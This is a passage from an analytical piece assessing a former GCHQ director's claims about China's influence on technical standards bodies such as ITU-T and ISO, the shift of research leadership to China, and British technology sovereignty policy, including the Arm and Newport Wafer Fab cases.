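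PA reported the warning in *UK faces ‘moment of reckoning’ over rising cybersecurity threats* (2021), published by LBC. The report left out the optimism and added references to both countries. It also applied the phrase "moment of reckoning" to Britain's cyber security, whereas Fleming had used it at Imperial for the larger problem of who would shape and control the technology.

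## Disputed claims about standards, leadership and sovereignty

Fleming returned to these claims in his RUSI lecture of 11 October 2022 and gave a darker account of China's motives. At Imperial he had mentioned China's growing population and its need for economic growth. At RUSI he said the Communist Party was strong but afraid of its own citizens, free trade and open technical standards, and that this drove it to seek control of the technology other people use. He added BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, to his examples, saying China was building it into exports to more than 120 countries. He also thought China's digital currency might one day help it evade sanctions like those on Russia.

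Beijing responded before Fleming spoke, as it had in 2021. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said his accusations had "no factual basis at all" and that China "does not force anyone into anything", according to Radio Free Asia's *China denies its technological advances are a global threat*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gave a muddled account of the lecture in *UK spy chief’s so-called ‘China tech threat’ a baseless accusation* (2022). It reported him as saying that BeiDou itself could contain an anti-satellite capability, though he had raised the two separately. It also presented Reuters' list of AI, synthetic biology and genetics as his own words from 2021.

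The newspaper carried one good reply, from Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese industry association, who asked why some Western countries could impose sanctions while others "cannot take precautions". Xiang nearly accepts Fleming's account of what the currency might be for, and disputes only whether that purpose is wrong.

Outsiders can test Fleming's claims about standards, technology leadership and control more easily than a theory about the Communist Party's fears. Several researchers have published relevant figures since 2021.

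### Is China seeking to dominate standards bodies?

The only example Fleming named was New IP, a proposed redesign of the Internet Protocol (IP). Under IP, computers split data into packets and label each with an address, and the network delivers them as best it can. Huawei proposed New IP in September 2019 to ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, with support from two state-owned phone companies and a government research institute. According to the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the open internet, it would have used addresses of varying length, guaranteed delivery times for some traffic, and linked many networks that each ran their own protocols. Huawei said holographic calls and remote surgery would need these features.

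Critics saw the design as a tool for censorship. The Financial Times reported in March 2020 that it included tracking features and a "shut up command" for blocking communications. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the existing protocol, objected on technical grounds. It said in its formal reply to ITU-T, *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), that it had seen no evidence of a need for the redesign, and that replacing the existing protocols from the top down would create "network islands". European phone companies feared having to replace equipment before it had paid for itself.

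Huawei renamed the New IP proposal in July 2020 without changing its substance. That December, two ITU-T study groups refused to take it up and agreed not to discuss it again until at least March 2022. New IP had already failed when Fleming spoke at Imperial, but parts of it came back. The Internet Society lists several related proposals from 2021, and Drolet's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC* adds two from ITU conferences in 2022. In 2025, DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA* still described New IP as "a zombie idea" that lingered in the study groups. Some of the later proposals were for fairly ordinary network research, so counting them all as New IP probably overstates its persistence.

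Even the original proposal is ambiguous evidence of what Beijing wanted. In *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Agenda*, Mueller and Yoo (2023) point out that China did not need a new protocol to censor its internet, because it already does so effectively through licensing, state-controlled connections to the outside world and rules that make companies liable for what users post. They think it equally plausible that Huawei and the government wanted a commercial lead in the next generation of network equipment. This argument is strong against the claim that China needed New IP at home, but weaker against Fleming's concern that governments elsewhere, lacking China's censorship system, might welcome equipment with the controls built in.

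Researchers have tried to measure China's wider role by counting the posts it holds, the proposals it makes and the standards that result. Two of the most detailed counts are in Barrett's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), which covers ISO and the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology, and CIRA's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), which is strongest on ITU-T. The American and German totals for ISO below come from ISO.

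| Measure | China | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO committee and working-group leaders, 2023 | 373, up from 21 in 1998 | United States 509, Germany 500 | Barrett; ISO |
| IEC committee secretariats, 2024 | 15, up from 6 in 2012 | Germany 38, United States 27 | Barrett |
| ITU-T study-group chairs, 2022–24 | 1 of 11 | 2 for China in the previous period | CIRA |
| Share of submissions to ITU-T study groups, 2021 | 53 per cent, up from 29 in 2012 | United States about 10 per cent in most years | CIRA |
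| Share of ITU-T projects with named supporters, 2017–22 | 65 per cent | Most projects name no supporter | CIRA |

China is one of several countries that hold many posts on standards committees, but it makes more submissions to ITU-T than everyone else combined. Posts are harder to get than submissions are to make, since each committee has only one secretariat and the country that holds it has to provide staff for years. ITU-T also counts comments and corrections as submissions, and the Chinese authorities pay for volume. In March 2022 one district of Beijing offered up to 30,000 yuan, then about £3,600, to any organisation that helped to write an international standard.

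Finished standards ought to be the best measure, but they are hard to count by country because ISO does not publish who wrote them. China's market regulator says the country led 1,079 international standards between 2021 and 2025, according to SESEC's *Major Outcomes of China’s International Standardization During 14th Five-Year Plan*. ISO and the IEC together published about 1,880 standards in 2023. If they published at that rate throughout the five years and all the Chinese-led standards were theirs, China's share would be about 11 per cent. ITU-T members formally rejected only two of 2,766 projects between 2017 and 2022, although sponsors dropped or postponed others. But approval there may not mean much, since Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) report in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* that many companies have stopped taking part in ITU-T or following its standards.

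The case for Fleming's claim of "concerted campaigns" rests more on how China organises its effort than on the totals. *China's rise as a standards power*, by the Dutch think tank Clingendael, says the Chinese state represents the country in the main standards bodies, rewards companies for leading work on standards, and had signed 90 standards agreements with 52 countries and regions by September 2019. European negotiators told Clingendael that China sometimes persuades others to vote with it, although the rules forbid members to align their votes. Sheehan and Feldgoise cite a Wall Street Journal report that organisers told Chinese participants at two telecoms meetings to back Huawei's proposal.

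They nevertheless think such manipulation is rare. They read 15 submissions from American companies and trade associations to a government inquiry and found only one that described undue Chinese influence, with two more asserting that the concern existed. The two researchers acknowledge that companies with business in China may have kept quiet, but they got the same impression from private conversations with standards engineers. They also note that Chinese standards experts see "no substance" in many of China's agreements with its partners. They are more concerned about railway deals in which Chinese lenders require Chinese standards, because the buyer may then depend on Chinese firms for maintenance. Such deals need no vote in a standards body, but the researchers found few documented cases.

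Other researchers regard China's participation as ordinary industrial competition. Internet Governance Project's *About that Chinese reinvention of the internet* (2020), which sharply criticises the reporting of New IP, argues that any country with an economy approaching America's would want to influence global standards. Barrett's figures support this. China's rise in ISO and the IEC mostly follows its growth in patents and research, while European countries hold more posts than their output would predict. Members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, still held 84 per cent of ISO's leadership posts in 2023. Barrett sees no capture of the standards bodies yet, though he thinks it could become a risk. China is not alone in its ambition to shape standards, since American and Australian strategies quoted by Barrett also call for standards to reflect those countries' values.

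China is clearly seeking more influence, and it dominates written submissions at ITU-T. The evidence does not show that it dominates ISO or the IEC. ISO and ITU could narrow the dispute by publishing who drafted each standard and how members voted. Fleming's case would be much stronger with one example of a Chinese standard that other countries opposed but then could not avoid using. New IP is not such an example, because it never became a standard.

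### Has technology leadership moved East?

If leadership means research, China now leads in most important technologies. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, ranks countries by their share of the most cited 10 per cent of papers in each technology on its list. Between 2003 and 2007 the United States led in 60 of 64 technologies, according to Coughter's summary for an American innovation organisation. Between 2019 and 2023 China led in 57. The University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI’s 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) reports that China leads in 66 of 74 in the December 2025 edition. Asia Times lists quantum computing among the eight where the United States still leads.

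China's first places rose from 57 to 66, but ASPI had added ten technologies to the list, and China's share was 89 per cent in both editions. Its margin over other countries may still be growing. A further update appeared in March 2026, and *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), an article in ASPI's own magazine, The Strategist, said that China was moving towards a "monopolistic position" in most of the fields. This refers to the concentration of leading research in one country, not to a lack of alternative suppliers.

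Simpler counts also put China ahead. Sahai (2026), in *How Leadership & Research Is Driving China's Tech Ascent*, cites a listing by the journal Nature with 59,472 papers for China and 37,995 for the United States. The column calls this a lead of 36 per cent, but China's total is 57 per cent larger. Fleming told his RUSI audience that China had made 43 per cent of the world's patent applications in 2019. A patent application shows that somebody thought an idea worth filing, not that it led to a product. Citations are better evidence of quality, but scientists tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which favours countries with large research systems. Companies also often keep their best work secret, so citation counts miss it.

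The evidence on products and market share is more mixed. China is the largest producer and exporter of electric vehicles, power batteries and solar panels, according to *Why China Succeeds* (2026), an admiring paper that gives no percentages. But Fleming's own example of the leading supplier of advanced chips was Taiwan, an Eastern democracy whose values he had no reason to fear. Depending on Taiwan is risky for British buyers because China might attack or blockade it. "Moving East" therefore covers both reliance on countries whose values he feared and reliance on friendly countries under threat. His preferred remedy of buying from like-minded countries addresses only the first problem.

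A country can lead in AI research without having the best AI products. ASPI ranks China first in research on generative AI, which produces text and images, and Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research as ASPI urges governments to partner* reports that ASPI rates the risk of a Chinese monopoly in the field as high. Yet as of late 2026, American companies have the strongest publicly available models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, are Chinese and some months behind. The Lowy Institute's *US-China* describes export controls as one of the main tools the United States has used to protect its lead.

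The strongest AI model may not be the safest one for a country other than the United States or China to rely on. A user of an American service can lose access if the company or the US government decides to cut it off. Someone who has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it, but still has to worry about what its developers trained it to do.

Anne Keast-Butler, Fleming's successor at GCHQ, called China "a tech superpower" in the agency's first annual lecture in May 2026 and spoke of "a narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead" (full text in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace*, 2026). That window has mostly closed in the research ASPI measures, but not in AI products and advanced chips. Judging Fleming's larger worry would also require knowing how many suppliers of each technology a British buyer would have left if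 the Chinese ones stopped selling, which counts of papers can't show.

### What must a country own?

Keast-Butler also addressed the question behind Fleming's pyramid. She defined sovereignty as a nation's ability to shape its own digital future. She said it "doesn't have to mean 'made in the UK'", provided the country carefully manages its supply chains, dependencies and data. She also said that keeping data at home and shutting out foreign technology "doesn't work".

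Both directors want open markets, and both treat cryptography separately from other technologies. But Fleming sorted technologies by how much control Britain needs over each, whereas Keast-Butler started from what the country must be able to do, such as reach its own data and know whom it is trusting. Her approach works better for a product like a cloud computing service, which Britain could not easily replace but might use safely if it held the encryption keys and could move its data elsewhere. She also mentioned "big tech dominance" alongside Chinese technology. Most of those big companies are American, so she at least acknowledged a dependence on allies that Fleming had left out.

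The best argument for ownership is that contracts and friendships can fail in a crisis. A foreign supplier may put its own country first, and its government may order it to stop supplying. But Britain is a medium-sized economy, and if it tried to make everything it needed, it would pay more for worse equipment and still import the parts. A domestic monopoly can also grow careless about security, a danger Fleming had raised in Singapore.

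British law mostly deals with who may buy sensitive companies. The National Security and Investment Act became law on 29 April 2021, six days after the Imperial lecture, and took effect in January 2022. Buyers must notify the government before acquiring more than a quarter of a company in certain fields, of which there were initially 17, including AI, quantum technology and computing hardware. Ministers can also examine other deals, including sales of intellectual property, for up to five years afterwards. They may approve a deal, attach conditions, block it or order the buyer to undo it. At RUSI, Fleming listed the Act among Britain's strengths.

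In November 2022 ministers used the Act to order Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, to sell at least 86 per cent of Newport Wafer Fab, a large chip factory in Wales. Vishay, an American company, bought it. This fits the pyramid's middle level, for trusted suppliers, fairly well, since the factory stayed in Britain and passed to an owner from a friendly country. It also shows that screening lets ministers reject a buyer they distrust but cannot guarantee a British one.

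The proposed sale of Arm raised the harder question of what to do when the buyer comes from an ally. Arm, based in Cambridge, designs the processors in nearly all smartphones and licenses the designs to competing chip makers. In September 2020 the American chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it for $40 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese group that had owned it since 2016. Oliver Dowden, then the digital secretary, intervened on national security grounds on 19 April 2021, four days before Fleming's lecture. He used an older law because the new Act was not yet in force.

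Hermann Hauser, who helped found Arm, argued that American ownership would let Washington decide which customers the company could serve. Britain's competition authority worried instead that Nvidia could restrict its rivals' access to Arm's designs. American regulators shared that concern and sued in December 2021 to block the deal. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal two months later, and SoftBank has since listed Arm's shares in New York.

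Those who opposed American ownership of Arm had a reasonable point, but ownership was only part of the problem. Arm was based in Britain and had a Japanese owner, yet it was still subject to American export rules. In 2019 it suspended work with Huawei for a time because some of its designs contained American technology. Britain's freedom to choose depended on what was inside a product as well as on who owned its maker, as it did when the government reversed its position on Huawei a year later.

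The same difficulty affects British policy on AI. The government set up a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025 with up to £500 million. In a speech in April 2026, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, announced a renewed push to reduce reliance on overseas technology while continuing to work with international partners. Mike Maddison, the head of the British cyber security company NCC Group, welcomed the speech in *UK Minister speech on AI sovereignty* (2026) but warned against "a false sense of control". Although his company sells the kind of security testing he recommends, the warning is sound, because a British model trained on Nvidia's chips, which a Taiwanese company manufactures, would still depend on two foreign suppliers. Such a model might be worth having anyway, because Britain could inspect it and keep it running if an overseas company withdrew its service.

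Deciding how much independence is worth paying for is partly a political choice. Officials could make a better informed choice by working out how long each critical service would keep running if the supplier or the supplier's government withdrew tomorrow, and what a replacement would cost.

Britain may not have enough people who understand both the technology and the countries that make it. A week after Fleming's 2022 lecture, Julia Voo wrote in RUSI's *The UK and the Chinese Technological Challenge* that the country's experts on China, cyber policy and emerging technology were few and scattered, with no consistent way to share what they knew. She wanted the government to bring them together, much as the NCSC already does with industry specialists, and to train more people for standards work.

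Voo also doubted that Britain's traditional allies would be enough. Each country has one vote at the ITU, and many governments find China's approach to technology attractive. Chinese companies had offered developing countries a combination of price and function not readily available elsewhere. China began its Belt and Road programme of overseas infrastructure in 2013. The G7 formally announced its $600 billion alternative in 2022, which Voo described as still only "a high-level intention".
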